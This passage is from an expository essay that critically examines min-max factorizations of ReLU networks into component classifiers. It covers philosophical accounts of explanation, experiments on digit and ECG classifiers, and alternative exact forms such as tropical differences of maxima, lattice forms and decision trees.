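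The frozen-gate components resemble the cook's stirring, because each is something the whole network can do under certain conditions. But the cook does stir while making the cake. When the network classifies an input, the component whose frozen gates match the actual ones corresponds to what the network did, and the others mostly correspond to things it did not do. On Cummins's account, exercising the simpler capacities in the right order must amount to exercising the complex one. The min-max equation only partly meets this condition, because one component gives the calculation that took place for each input, but that calculation does not include the selection among components.

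Cummins also offers a way to judge how interesting an analysis is. It explains more if the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original one and different in kind, because more of the explanation must then come from how they are organized. His example of a poor analysis explains the noise of the circulatory system by the noises of its parts. Everything in it may be true, but it explains little because the parts' capacities are the same in kind as the one being explained.

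By Cummins's measure, the first round of a factorization does not do very well, because it explains a classifier by other classifiers with the same inputs and only one hidden layer fewer. Expanding all the way down to affine functions would do much better, since these are very simple and almost all of the explanation would lie in how they are organized. But nobody could read the combining rule. The case for stopping early depends on whether a person can understand the result, which Cummins's measure does not consider.

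In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) separate structure from physical implementation more formally. They describe AI models with diagrams of boxes and wires, and treat the diagram separately from the functions that fill the boxes. The usual diagram of a neural network follows its neurons or layers. A min-max equation has a different diagram, in which the input goes to every component and the components' outputs go into boxes for minimum and maximum. Neither diagram is interpretable by itself, because somebody still has to give the boxes a meaning, as Tull and colleagues note for individual neurons.

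### Is the equation an unfinished description of a mechanism?

Some philosophers doubt that functional analysis is a separate kind of explanation from mechanistic explanation. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, describes a mechanistic explanation as one that represents the organized working parts on which a behaviour depends. A working part is an object together with what it does. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that a functional analysis is only a sketch of a mechanism, which becomes a full mechanistic explanation once scientists fill in the missing structure.

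This debate is mostly about brains, where much of the structure is still unknown. In an artificial network every weight is available, so we can try to fill in the sketch. The network whose equation is min(2R(x) + 1, R(x) + 2) consists of three neurons and the weights between them. It has no separate parts that compute the two terms, and no part that takes the minimum. So the equation is not an unfinished description of this network's mechanism, though it would be a good sketch of the larger network that has a separate block for each component.

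A closely related condition also implies that the components are not physical parts. Craver's *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* takes from Cummins the idea that a role function is a capacity of an item that helps explain a capacity of the system containing it. The neurons p and q are such items, and a module would be too. The only candidate for a component function is the entire network with some of its gates held fixed, and the entire network is not one of its own working parts.

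The equation can still explain something. In *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, Barrett (2014) defends the older view that psychological explanations can succeed even when nothing is known about the underlying neurology. *Psychology and Neuroscience* (2022) objects on different grounds that Piccinini and Craver support a claim about what functional analyses are with reasons about what they ought to be.

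Rumana defends the sketch argument only for explanations that aim to include everything that made a difference to a single event. She accepts that a functional answer can be enough for questions of the form "why this rather than that?" This distinction fits the min-max equation well. A negative component under the outermost minimum is enough to explain why the ECG network classified a recording as abnormal rather than normal, and this explanation mentions no neurons. An explanation of how the network arrived at its output has to include the weights and the actual gate pattern.

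Even so, the equation implies less about the system's inner workings than a typical functional analysis in psychology does. Rumana discusses a 1969 memory experiment by Saul Sternberg, in which people saw a list of numbers and then decided whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long whether it had or not. Sternberg inferred that they checked the whole list before answering, because otherwise they would have been faster on average when there was a match. This explanation leaves out the brain, but it would still be false if people stopped at the first match. The min-max equation, by contrast, is true even though the network never compares its components.

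## What did the factorization show in trained networks?

A factorization is useful for interpretation only if people can describe its components, and no theorem guarantees that they can. Snyder and Vishwanath therefore tried the method on networks that classify handwritten digits and points in a plane (in the logical-circuits paper) and heartbeats (in the ECG study). Most of the evidence is pictures that they judged by eye, so it matters how they selected the pictures and what they compared them with.

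### Points in a plane

The plane experiments used networks of three sizes and three sets of points. Apart from shifting and scaling, each harder dataset contains the easier ones, so a rule that classifies the hardest one correctly also works for the others. A straight line separates the two classes in the easiest dataset. Networks of every size almost always learned a straight decision boundary there, although the largest could have fitted the same points with a far more complicated one. Getting a bent boundary required adding noisy points to the training data.

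On the second dataset, the largest network, with nine hidden layers, factored into an OR of six linear classifiers. A linear classifier in the plane has two weights and a constant, so six of them have 18 numbers in total. The network has 1,743 weights and constants, so the equation is about a hundred times shorter. The caption under the circuit incorrectly gives the network's count as roughly 700,000.

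Each linear classifier accepts every point on one side of a line. An OR of six accepts a point if at least one of them does, so the rejected points are those on the rejecting side of all six lines. These points form a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. This fact about the classifier is hard to see in the 1,743 numbers, but anyone could see it by coloring in a plot of the plane, which is much simpler than factoring the network. The six classifiers are also partly redundant, according to the paper.

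The experiment shows that an exact equation can be very short even when the network is much larger than its task requires. But on the hardest dataset, the same architecture had 144 gate patterns at the decision boundary, and the paper includes no circuit for that case.

### Handwritten digits

A network that classifies images is a better test, because nobody can plot its decision boundary. Snyder and Vishwanath used MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. They trained networks to output yes for 5 to 9 and no for 0 to 4. These labels don't distinguish a 7 from an 8, or a 0 from a 1.

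"Factoring a Neural Network into an Equation of Black-Box Functions" interprets each component by giving it images of every digit and recording how often it outputs yes for each digit. Components near the network's output often separated individual digits from the rest. In one network with three hidden layers, the resulting circuit was simple enough to describe in plain English. That network was trained on 50,000 images and correctly classified 98% of them, along with 94% of the validation images.

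Another network with the same settings reached 96% on training images and 93% on test images, but had a much stranger circuit. One of its components came close to solving the whole task, except that it rejected many sevens. The circuit corrected this in two steps:

(nearly correct OR accepts 0 and 7) AND rejects 0, 1, 2 and 3.

When the nearly correct component rejects a seven, the component that accepts 0 and 7 still lets it through. A zero also passes the OR, but the last component then rejects it. The authors found it unclear why a component that accepts sevens should also accept zeros. In the equation, though, that component's answer for zeros doesn't affect the result, because the AND removes them anyway. Training only adjusts the output of the whole network and doesn't require each component to be a sensible classifier by itself.

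The paper states that individual digits appeared as intermediate steps "virtually always", but it gives no count and no rule for deciding when a component has picked out a digit. The circuits differed between runs, unlike those for points in a plane. The authors had time for 21 runs, varying the architecture and the number of training images. They write that most of the circuits were interesting, and that their real criterion for showing one was whether it fitted neatly on a page. They showed only parts of each circuit. They also tried tasks with just a few digits, but dropped them because the circuits were too trivial.

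The published circuits were chosen to fit on a page, so they are probably simpler and easier to read than a typical circuit. Two networks with the same settings and almost the same accuracy had very different circuits, so a circuit describes one trained network rather than a general method for telling high digits from low ones.

### Did the digits come from the equation?

Other work on the same kind of task makes it less surprising that components single out digits. *Subclass Distillation* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2020) used the same division of MNIST into 0–4 and 5–9. The network had ten outputs, five for each class, and the probability of a class was the sum of its five outputs' probabilities. The training labels gave only the class of each image, and an extra term in the training objective encouraged the network to spread the images over all the outputs. The ten outputs then largely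 corresponded to the ten digits, without any min-max equation.

In a similar experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories, Müller and colleagues combined the categories into two classes of five. After they matched each output to a category, 64.6% of the photographs were in the right category with the additional term and 39.3% without it. Guessing within the correct class would give 20%. Snyder and Vishwanath used no such term, so this experiment alone does not show that digits would have appeared in their networks without the factorization.

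In a closer comparison, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (*No Subclass Left Behind*, 2020) trained ordinary networks to separate digits below 5 from the rest. They had removed 95% of the eights, which makes it hard for an ordinarily trained network to do well on that digit. After training, they applied a clustering algorithm, which groups similar items without using labels, to the values in the last hidden layer. In 80% of trials, one cluster contained at least 74% of the remaining eights. Eights made up at least 54% of that cluster, compared with only 1.2% of the images in their class. In 60% of trials, the algorithm also divided the sevens into two groups with different handwriting styles.

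The effect can persist even when the last layer seems to contain only the label. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with its ten categories paired into five labels. Images with the same label ended up with almost the same values in the last layer, but clustering the small remaining differences recovered the original ten categories.

Images of the same digit resemble each other, and ordinary training preserves some of that similarity in the hidden layers. Every component contains the original network's lower layers, so it can separate digits using differences already present there. The grouping by digit is therefore evidence about what those layers compute, more than about the merits of the min-max equation. Unlike clustering, though, the equation shows exactly how the groups affect the answer. Clustering might reveal a group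 of zeros and sevens, but it would not explain why accepting the zeros is harmless.

### Replacing a component that had memorized fours

Snyder and Vishwanath also used a circuit to improve a network. They trained the nine-layer architecture, with an added linear layer of four neurons, on only 1,000 images of digits. It classified all the training images correctly but only 78% of the test images. This gap, called overfitting, suggests that the network had memorized particular images.

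The circuit contained a broad component, which did most of the work but accepted some fours, and a second component whose main effect was to reject fours. An AND joined the two. The table gives the share of fours that each classifier wrongly accepted:

| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Broad component alone | 9% | 48% |
| Whole network | 0% | 45% |
| Repaired classifier | not reported | 9% |

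On the training images, the component for fours removed all the errors that the broad component had left. On new images, it removed only 3 of 48 percentage points of error. "Factoring a Neural Network into an Equation of Black-Box Functions" concludes that the component had memorized the fours in the training set, and the difference between the two results supports that conclusion.

They then trained a replacement, called a "prosthetic", to reject 4s and accept 5s through 9s. It had the same architecture and used 250 of the same 1,000 images. Combining the prosthetic with the broad component gave the repaired classifier, with 83% test accuracy.

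The paper's figures do not support its claim that the fours account for most of the overfitting. About one MNIST image in ten is a four, so wrongly accepting 45% of them lowers accuracy by roughly 4.5 percentage points, about a fifth of the network's 22-point test error. Reducing the error rate on fours to 9% would gain about 3.6 points, and the rest of the five-point improvement must come from other digits or from rounding.

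It is also unclear how much the circuit contributed to the repair. A simpler repair would have kept the whole network and added the prosthetic with another AND. This combination would accept an image only if the broad component, the old component for fours and the prosthetic all accepted it. The repaired classifier needs only the broad component and the prosthetic to accept an image, so it accepts every image that the simpler combination would, and possibly more. The simpler combination would therefore also have accepted at most 9% of the fours. Building it would only require knowing that the network has trouble with fours, which a list of its errors by digit would show. Removing the old component could still have helped with images of 5 to 9 that it wrongly rejected, but the paper does not measure this separately.

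The improvement could have other causes. The prosthetic's training labels identified the fours, while the original network's labels were only "high" or "low". The repaired classifier also combines parts of two separately trained networks, and combining networks (ensembling) often improves accuracy by itself. The authors did not run two obvious comparisons, a plain ensemble of two networks trained on the original labels and a new network trained with the fours identified. They describe only one repair.

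Sohoni and colleagues' experiment provides an example of such a comparison. They used their clusters to train a new network to reduce the error in whichever cluster had the highest error. Accuracy on the worst digit rose from 93.9% with ordinary training to 95.7%, while a network trained with the true digit labels reached 96.8%. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 98.7% to 98.1%. These results show how much the discovered groups helped compared with using no groups or the correct ones. The repair has no similar baselines, but it does show that someone can find a faulty component, give it a plausible description and replace it without making the classifier worse.

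### Heartbeats

In the ECG study, Snyder and Vishwanath moved from digits to data with less obvious categories. A typical beat on an ECG begins with a small bump, the P wave. This is followed by a dip (the Q wave), a tall spike (the R wave) and another dip (the S wave).

The recordings came from the PhysioNet 2017 Challenge, a competition to classify heart rhythms. Its 12,186 recordings were made with a handheld device and last from 9 to 61 seconds. The organizers released 8,528 of them for training. Snyder and Vishwanath removed those that were too noisy and those with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, which left two classes, normal and other rhythms. They set aside a random 20% for testing, cut the recordings into single beats, and aligned the beats at their peaks.

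Each beat received the label of its whole recording. This makes the task harder because some rhythm disorders show up in the time between beats and not in the shape of any one beat, so a beat labeled "other" can look entirely normal. The paper gives this and the narrow late layers as two reasons why the network reached only 74% accuracy. It compares this with accuracies in the low 80s for other models in the challenge, but the original task had four categories and used whole recordings. The paper does not report the accuracy of always answering "normal", which is needed to judge the 74%.

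The equation reproduces the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so an interpretation of it describes a classifier that is wrong about a quarter of the time. The authors hope that components will eventually teach doctors something about disease, but that would require separate evidence that a component's rule is medically correct.

They expanded the last two hidden layers. The first round gave

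N(x) = min(φ_b(x), φ_c(x), φ_d(x)),

so the network classifies a beat as normal only if all three components do. The next round divided φ_d into two further components, φ_g and φ_h, while φ_c did not divide any further.

For the digits, the authors described each component by its answers to all images. They write that this did not work well for ECGs, because the resulting descriptions were correct but not the simplest ones. Instead, they drew only the beats that the equation assigned to each component, overlaying thousands of nearly transparent lines, blue for beats the network called normal and red for the others. This is a reasonable way to display a component, since it equals the network's output on its own region. But the authors adopted this method after the earlier one had worked poorly, and they chose the transparency and line width by eye, so the pictures partly reflect a search for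 a display that looked clear.

The most striking result was a set of beat groups that came from a coding mistake and had nothing to do with the heart. Some recordings were upside down, and the code, adapted from an earlier study, lacked the step that corrects this. In an inverted beat the R wave points down, and the alignment step placed it where either the Q wave or the S wave would normally be.

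The three components in the first round differed mainly in how they treated these inverted beats. After the second round, φ_g determined the answer for most of the inverted beats that had belonged to φ_d, and φ_h determined it for the upright ones and some inverted ones. Snyder and Vishwanath could then identify possible reasons why the network rejected upright beats. The R wave rose too slowly in some, and the P wave was too deep in others.

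They call the accident "extremely fortuitous", with some justification. The network was not given labels for the upside-down recordings, yet the factorization revealed which ones they were. Medical data often contain unnoticed faults, and a method that exposes them would be useful even if it discovered nothing new about disease. But the study does not report how many inverted and upright beats fell in each region. Inverting a beat also changes its shape more than most disorders would, so almost any method of grouping beats might have separated the inverted ones.

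The authors describe the method as fragile and not ready for clinicians. For example, it could fail on data whose decision boundary is close to a circle, because the boundary would consist of so many flat pieces that the equation would become too long. They also report that interpretable components seemed to turn up whenever they found a way to display them. This may be true, but it is hard to test while the same people choose the display and judge the result.

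### Does further factoring give purer groups?

The ECG study's most general claim is that each further round of factoring produces groups of beats more alike in shape. The authors find this remarkable because they know of no theory that predicts it. But if "more alike" means a smaller average variance within groups, part of the result follows from how they formed the groups, because each round splits the previous round's groups without moving beats between them.

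Suppose that n beats have the average shape m, and that one divides them into groups, where group j has nⱼ beats and the average shape mⱼ. The law of total variance states that

V = W + Σⱼ (nⱼ/n)·‖mⱼ − m‖².

Here V is the variance of all the beats, W is the average variance within the groups (weighted by their sizes), and the last term measures how far apart the groups' averages are. V does not depend on the grouping, and the last term cannot be negative, so W is never larger than V. For the same reason, dividing a group again lowers W or leaves it unchanged, even if the division is meaningless.

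Four beats with heights of 1, 2, 9 and 10 are enough to show this:

| Groups | Average variance within groups |
|---|---|
| {1, 2, 9, 10} | 16.25 |
| {1, 2} and {9, 10} | 0.25 |
| {1, 9} and {2, 10} | 16 |
| {1, 10} and {2, 9} | 16.25 |

Separating low beats from high ones lowers the variance by a lot. Grouping 1 with 9 and 2 with 10 is pointless, but it still lowers the variance slightly. The variance stays the same only when the groups have equal averages, as in the last row.

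Measuring how well the groups match known categories presents a similar problem. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, a textbook chapter, defines purity as the share of items that belong to the most common category in their group. It warns that high purity is easy to achieve with many groups, since a group with one item is always perfectly pure. Dividing a group never lowers purity. The chapter recommends a normalized measure that also accounts for the number of groups.

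In *Document Clustering Evaluation*, De Vries, Geva and Trotman (2012) propose subtracting the score of a random grouping from a grouping's own score, so that it gets no credit for what chance would achieve. They call a grouping "ineffective" if it scores well but is of no use. When they applied the correction to the spread within groups of documents, it revealed a best number of groups that the uncorrected score had not shown.

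The law of total variance constrains only the average variance within groups, so a single group can vary more than the whole set. In the last row of the table, the group {1, 10} has a variance of 20.25, more than the 16.25 for all four beats together. The law therefore does not fully explain why φ_g and φ_h both look tidier than φ_d in the ECG pictures.

Random division also has very little effect on large groups. Dividing n beats at random into k groups reduces the variance within groups by an average fraction of (k − 1)/(n − 1), which for 4,000 beats and two groups is 0.025%, far too little to see. Two random halves of the beats in φ_d would have looked almost the same as the whole, but the pictures of φ_g and φ_h were clearly different. So the factorization almost certainly did better than chance.

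But doing better than chance is easy. Any rule that usually puts similar beats in the same group will produce visibly tidier groups, even a rule as crude as checking whether the voltage at one moment is above or below a certain value. Two other comparisons would be more informative:

- **Ordinary clustering.** One could apply a standard clustering algorithm to the beats themselves, and to the five values at the cut layer, with the same number of groups as the factorization. If this produced the same groups, the equation would not have been necessary to find them.
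- **An untrained network.** A network with random weights also has a min-max equation, and its components also divide the beats into regions. Each component is a continuous function, so beats with nearly identical shapes would often share a region even without training. If these groups looked equally tidy, the tidiness would come from the similarity of the beats and not from anything the network acquired in training.

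Snyder and Vishwanath did not run either comparison, or one with random groups. A clustering algorithm might well produce tidier groups than the factorization, because many such algorithms directly minimize the variance within groups. If so, tidiness would not be a reason to prefer the min-max equation. The factorization would still have some value because, unlike the clusters, it has an exact connection to the network's answers.

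A stronger test would compare the groups with information that wasn't used to form them. Sohoni and colleagues did this with photographs of skin lesions that a network had classified as benign or malignant. Many of the benign photographs contained a brightly colored patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of trials, the clustering algorithm also split the benign photographs that had no patch into more than one cluster. In one of these clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had required a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. Neither the network nor the algorithm had information about biopsies.

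This grouping also had practical consequences. The probability that the network ranked a random malignant photograph above a random benign one was 0.957 overall, but only 0.875 when the benign photographs showed lesions that had required a biopsy. A hospital that relied on the overall figure would have overestimated the network's performance on the cases doctors find hardest.

The inverted heartbeats would allow a similar check. The code that Snyder and Vishwanath left out identifies upside-down recordings, so one could use it to mark every inverted beat and count how many fall into each component's region. Repeating the count for a clustering algorithm and an untrained network would show whether the factorization separates the inverted beats any better than they do.

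## How many other equations fit the same network?

The groups of heartbeats in the ECG study depended on the equation as well as on the network. Infinitely many other exact equations fit the same network, and some of them would have grouped the beats differently. The two-neuron network from the derivation shows how much can change:

N(x) = −0.5 + R(x) − 2R(x − 1).

The output is −0.5 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 1, and falls after that. The answer is yes from x = 0.5 to x = 1.5.

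### Minimum first or maximum first

The derivation put a maximum outermost. With the minimum outermost, the equation becomes

N(x) = min( max(−0.5, x − 0.5), max(1.5 − 2x, 1.5 − x) ).

This equation pairs the same four affine functions differently. The first maximum equals N up to x = 1, and the second equals N from there on, so the two component regions meet at 1. With the maximum outermost, they meet at 0. An analyst who sorts the inputs −1, 0.5 and 2 by region would therefore group 0.5 with −1 under this equation, but with 2 when the maximum is outermost.

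The neuron with the positive weight switches at 0, and the neuron with the negative weight switches at 1. An outermost minimum groups inputs according to which negatively weighted neurons are on, while an outermost maximum groups them according to which positively weighted neurons are on.

The explanations in words also differ. With the minimum first, one component accepts everything from 0.5 upward and the other accepts everything up to 1.5, so the network accepts inputs that are neither too low nor too high. With the maximum first, one component rejects every input and the other accepts exactly the right interval, so the OR between them explains nothing.

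Snyder and Vishwanath prove that both orders give the network's exact value, so in the derivation's game the score is the same whichever player chooses first. The order can be chosen again in every round of the expansion, and even separately for each component, because the algorithm expands components separately. In the ECG study, they put the minimum first to get explanations joined by AND, and they show pictures only for this order.

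Even that reason depends on which class counts as "yes". If the network output −N instead, so that "yes" meant an abnormal beat, the same groups would come from an outermost maximum, because −min(a, b) = max(−a, −b).

Both orders give the same function after any single complete round, because the two lists of gates affect separate terms. In the example, both equations send negative inputs to −0.5, inputs between 0 and 1 to x − 0.5, and inputs above 1 to 1.5 − x. The order changes only the intermediate groups, but these determine whether the explanation starts with an AND or an OR.

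### What a component does outside its region

In the equation with the minimum first, the second component is 1.5 − 2x for negative inputs and 1.5 − x for positive ones. Its region starts at 1, so its behaviour below zero never affects the output. One can replace it with 1.5 − x everywhere:

N(x) = min( max(−0.5, x − 0.5), 1.5 − x ).

At x = −1, the old component was 3.5 and the new one is 2.5. The first component is −0.5, which is smaller than both, so the output stays the same.

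A component under a single minimum can take any values outside its region as long as they are never below N. If several functions are never below N, and at every input at least one of them equals N, then their minimum is exactly N. The second component could therefore equal 1.5 − x from 1 upward and oscillate between a thousand and a million below 1.

Snyder and Vishwanath recognize this freedom when they write that the components "could be any strange functions satisfying the same equations".

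This freedom affects how to read the digit circuits, because the paper describes each component by its answers to all images, including those outside its region. A component under an outermost minimum must accept every image that the network accepts, because its value is never below the network's. But if another component is responsible for rejecting an image, this one may accept or reject it.

In practice, the algorithm derives these values from the weights, and a first-round component predicts what the network would output with certain gates frozen. That can be a good reason to study a component outside its region, but it is separate from the equation's exactness. The ECG pictures avoid the problem by showing only the beats in each component's region, though they still depend on how the equation defines the regions.

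### Any grouping at all

An exact equation can have any regions one likes. Let S₁, …, Sₖ be closed sets (sets that include their own edges) that together cover all inputs. Let dᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point of Sᵢ, which is zero if x is in the set. Then

N(x) = min over i of [ N(x) + dᵢ(x) ].

The proof takes two lines:

1. Distances are never negative, so no term is below N(x), and every x lies in at least one set, whose term is exactly N(x).
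2. Term i equals N(x) only where dᵢ(x) = 0, which is the set Sᵢ itself, so the component regions are exactly the chosen sets.

For the two-neuron network, one could cut the number line at every whole number and assign the intervals alternately to two sets, with the interval from 0 to 1 in the first set and the interval from 1 to 2 in the second. At x = 0.5, the network's output is 0 and the two terms are 0 and 0.5. At x = 1.5, the output is again 0, but the terms are 0.5 and 0. The equation puts these inputs in different groups only because of where somebody chose to cut the line.

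The same construction works for the heartbeats. Suppose we toss a coin for each training beat. The first set contains every possible input whose nearest training beat got heads, and the second contains those whose nearest got tails. Ties go in both sets. Both sets are closed, and together they cover the input space. Unless two identical beats got different results, the ECG network therefore has an exact min-max equation whose two "model concepts" are the beats that got heads and the beats that got tails.

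Allowing only ReLU networks as components would not rule this out. Using straight-line distance to find the nearest beat gives the two sets flat sides. If dᵢ is then defined by the largest difference in any single coordinate, N + dᵢ is piecewise linear, so some ReLU network computes it.

Exactness alone therefore does not support any particular grouping. Snyder and Vishwanath similarly say of their own method that the samples "could take any arrangement with sufficiently expressive lower layers".

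The distance equation and the ECG equation are equally exact, but their components differ in origin and complexity. In the distance equation, the analyst chooses the groups by hand, and each component contains the entire network plus an extra calculation, so one could object that the construction is a trick. The ECG equation has the advantage that its groups come from the network's weights and each component has fewer layers than the network.

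### Changing the numbers at the cut layer

Factorizations need not use minima and maxima. Let h(x) be the list of numbers that the cut layer passes on, and let g be the rest of the network, so that N(x) = g(h(x)). If T is any invertible function, then

g(h(x)) = (g∘T⁻¹)((T∘h)(x)).

T changes the list of numbers h(x), and T⁻¹ changes it back before g uses it. If the numbers in h(x) count as components, so do those in T(h(x)), with a different combining rule.

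The refrigerator network gives a simple example. Its two components are a = x − 1 and b = 5 − x, and its output is min(a, b). Let T replace a and b with their sum and difference:

u = a + b = 4
v = a − b = 2x − 6

The combining rule becomes (u − |v|)/2, so the output is 2 − |x − 3|. The explanation changes from "not too cold AND not too warm" to "within 2 degrees of 3". Both are correct and easy to understand, but the new one has one condition instead of two.

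In the ECG network, an invertible map T could replace the five numbers at the cut with five mixtures of them. If T is affine, the next layer's weights can absorb T⁻¹, so the neurons above the cut hold the same values as before and the min-max components remain the same functions of the heartbeat. But each of the five numbers now has a different meaning, so an analyst who interprets them individually could reach a different explanation.

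Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, treats some of this ambiguity as harmless. A neuron f and a formula g encode the same quantity if f(x) = φ(g(x)) for some invertible function φ, because each then determines the other. For example, a neuron that computes the cube of a rectangle's area still encodes the area. This definition is useful for classifiers because their training labels do not fix the scale of the output, so a network may base its answer on a simple quantity but output a distorted version of it.

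To search for such a formula, Wetzel uses gradients. The gradient of a function lists how fast its output changes with each input, and the chain rule gives

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x))·∇g(x).

The two gradients therefore lie along the same line but can differ in length. Wetzel removes the function that squeezes the classifier's output into the range from 0 to 1, then uses a genetic algorithm to search for a readable formula whose gradients have the same directions as the network's. The algorithm repeatedly varies formulas and keeps the best ones.

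Matching directions do not always mean that a single φ works everywhere, although Wetzel offers a proof that they do under certain conditions. For example, for inputs between −1 and 1, let g(x) = x², and let f(x) be x² for negative inputs and x⁴ for the rest. The slopes of f and g have the same sign at every input. But g is 0.25 at both −0.5 and 0.5, while f is 0.25 at −0.5 and 0.0625 at 0.5, so no φ can turn g into f.

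Wetzel's approach also leaves open how to mix several numbers. Suppose two neurons hold the width and height of a package. The sum and difference of these two numbers contain the same information, but neither can be computed from the width alone or the height alone. Treating rescaled versions of one neuron as equivalent therefore does not determine which pair to use.

Min-max equations allow less rescaling, because each component has to equal the network's output on its region. This restriction disappears if only the yes-or-no answer matters. Multiplying the refrigerator's first component by 10 gives min(10(x − 1), 5 − x), which has the same sign as before at every temperature. But the two terms are now equal at about 1.4 degrees instead of 3, so a sample at 2 degrees changes groups. If an equation is correct only in sign, then, the way it sorts samples into groups depends on the scale of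 each component.

Wetzel points out more generally that reproducing a network's output does not guarantee finding the features the network uses. This also applies to exact equations.

### Other exact forms

Mathematicians and computer scientists have developed several other ways to rewrite a ReLU network exactly. If one expands them down to the input, all of them have affine functions as leaves, but they differ in which functions they use and how they combine them:

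| Form | Leaves | Combining rule | Two-neuron example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max equation from the weights | Affine functions, one for each choice of gates | Nested minima and maxima | min( max(−0.5, x − 0.5), max(1.5 − 2x, 1.5 − x) ) |
| Difference of maxima | Affine functions | Two maxima and a subtraction | max(−0.5, x − 0.5) − max(0, 2x − 2) |
| Lattice form | The network function's own affine pieces | A maximum of minima or a minimum of maxima | min( max(−0.5, x − 0.5), 1.5 − x ) |
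| Decision tree | Affine functions | Questions that select one leaf | −0.5 if x < 0; x − 0.5 if 0 ≤ x < 1; 1.5 − x if x ≥ 1 |

#### Differences of maxima

Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018), in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, build the difference one layer at a time. Suppose that each number a layer passes on is already a difference F − G, where F and G are maxima of affine functions. A neuron in the next layer has positive weights A₊, negative weights of size A₋ and a constant b. Its value before R is H − K, where

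H = A₊F + A₋G + b
K = A₊G + A₋F.

H and K contain no minus signs, so both are again maxima of affine functions. Applying R gives max(0, H − K) = max(K, H) − K, which has the required form, and the same step works for the next layer.

The word "tropical" refers to an algebra that replaces addition with taking the maximum, and multiplication with ordinary addition. In this algebra, a maximum of affine functions with whole-number slopes corresponds to a polynomial, and subtraction corresponds to division. A ReLU network with whole-number weights is therefore a ratio of two tropical polynomials. By the same argument, a network with other weights is also a difference of maxima.

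Neither maximum is a useful classifier by itself, because the answer depends on which of the two is larger. At x = 2 in the example, they have the values 1.5 and 2, and the output is −0.5. Neither equals the output, so this form does not sort inputs into component regions. One can convert it into a form that does by subtracting every term of the second maximum from every term of the first:

maxᵢ fᵢ − maxⱼ gⱼ = maxᵢ minⱼ (fᵢ − gⱼ).

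In the example, the four differences are the four leaves of the min-max equation.

The same function can be written as a difference of maxima in infinitely many ways. Adding R(x − 7) to both maxima in the example leaves the output unchanged but gives each maximum an extra piece. *Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions* (Brandenburg, Grillo and Hertrich, 2024) therefore studies versions with as few pieces as possible. For a network with one hidden layer, we get the smallest version by merging any neurons that switch at the same inputs, then collecting the neurons with positive weights in one maximum and those with negative weights in the other. This version is unique except that we can add the same affine function to both maxima.

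For piecewise linear functions in general, nobody knows a finite procedure that always finds a smallest version. Brandenburg and colleagues make the search finite by deciding in advance where the two maxima may bend. The remaining possibilities form a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides, and any smallest version is at one of its corners. But the analyst again has to choose where to allow bends.

#### Lattice forms

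A difference of maxima, or a min-max equation derived from the weights, can contain affine functions that the network never computes. *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (2020) gives a formula with one maximum and one layer of minima. Its leaves cover every way of turning the gates on or off. By contrast, *Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions* (Ovchinnikov, 2002) uses only the affine pieces that appear in the function.

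The two-neuron network has three such pieces: −0.5, x − 0.5 and 1.5 − x. They cross at 0, 1 and 2, and their order stays the same between these points. For each interval, Ovchinnikov takes the minimum of the active piece and all the pieces above it:

| Interval | Active piece | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | −0.5 | min(−0.5, 1.5 − x) |
| 0 to 1 | x − 0.5 | min(x − 0.5, 1.5 − x) |
| 1 to 2 | 1.5 − x | min(x − 0.5, 1.5 − x) |
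| Above 2 | 1.5 − x | min(−0.5, x − 0.5, 1.5 − x) |

The network's output is the maximum of these minima. The third row repeats the second, and the fourth can never be larger than the others, so two terms are enough:

N(x) = max( min(−0.5, 1.5 − x), min(x − 0.5, 1.5 − x) ).

Each minimum equals the output on its own interval and must not exceed the output anywhere else. Ovchinnikov proves that it never does by showing that, for any two regions, some affine piece is at or below the function on the first and at or above it on the second. The proof needs a convex set of inputs. On a set made of three triangles with a gap between two of them, Ovchinnikov gives a function that has two affine pieces but cannot be written as any combination of their minima and maxima.

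The earlier max-first equation used 1.5 − 2x as its fourth leaf. The lattice form uses 1.5 − x instead, which is already one of the function's pieces, so this form has three different leaves rather than four.

A lattice form can also be written in either order, as a maximum of minima or a minimum of maxima. Xu, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Error-free approximation of explicit linear MPC through lattice piecewise affine expression*, use both orders to check approximations of piecewise linear control rules, which tell a machine how to act in each state. They sample the rule at many points, record the affine piece at each point and build both forms from these pieces. If the samples include every affine piece, the maximum of minima is never above the true rule and the minimum of maxima is never below it, so both are exact wherever they agree.

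The same check would work for a ReLU network with too many gate patterns to list, but it would be hard to know whether the samples had missed a piece.

#### Decision trees

One can also write the network as a decision tree instead of using minima and maxima. Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations*, go through the neurons in order and branch on whether each one is on or off. Once the earlier branches are fixed, a neuron's value is an affine function of the input, so each branch tests a linear inequality. Each path ends in the affine function that the network computes for the inputs that follow it.

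For the two-neuron network, the first question is whether x is at least 0, and the second is whether x is at least 1. The answers cannot be "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, so the procedure removes that path. It also merges parts of the tree that it identifies as computing the same function. The result is a decision diagram, in which several paths can lead to the same node.

A decision tree selects a leaf without comparing it with the others, so a leaf can have any values outside its region without affecting the output. A component under a minimum, however, has to stay at or above N outside its own region. One can also add and subtract decision trees, and subtracting the trees of two networks gives a tree that shows exactly where the networks differ and by how much.

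The order of the questions can also vary. Asking first whether x is at least 0 splits the inputs at 0, as the min-max equation does with the maximum outermost, while starting with whether x is at least 1 splits them at 1, as the equation does with the minimum outermost. Schlüter and colleagues do not guarantee a single standard tree for each function. Fixing one order for all questions would typically make the tree's size doubly exponential in the number of neurons.

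## Does the function a network computes ever fix its factorization?

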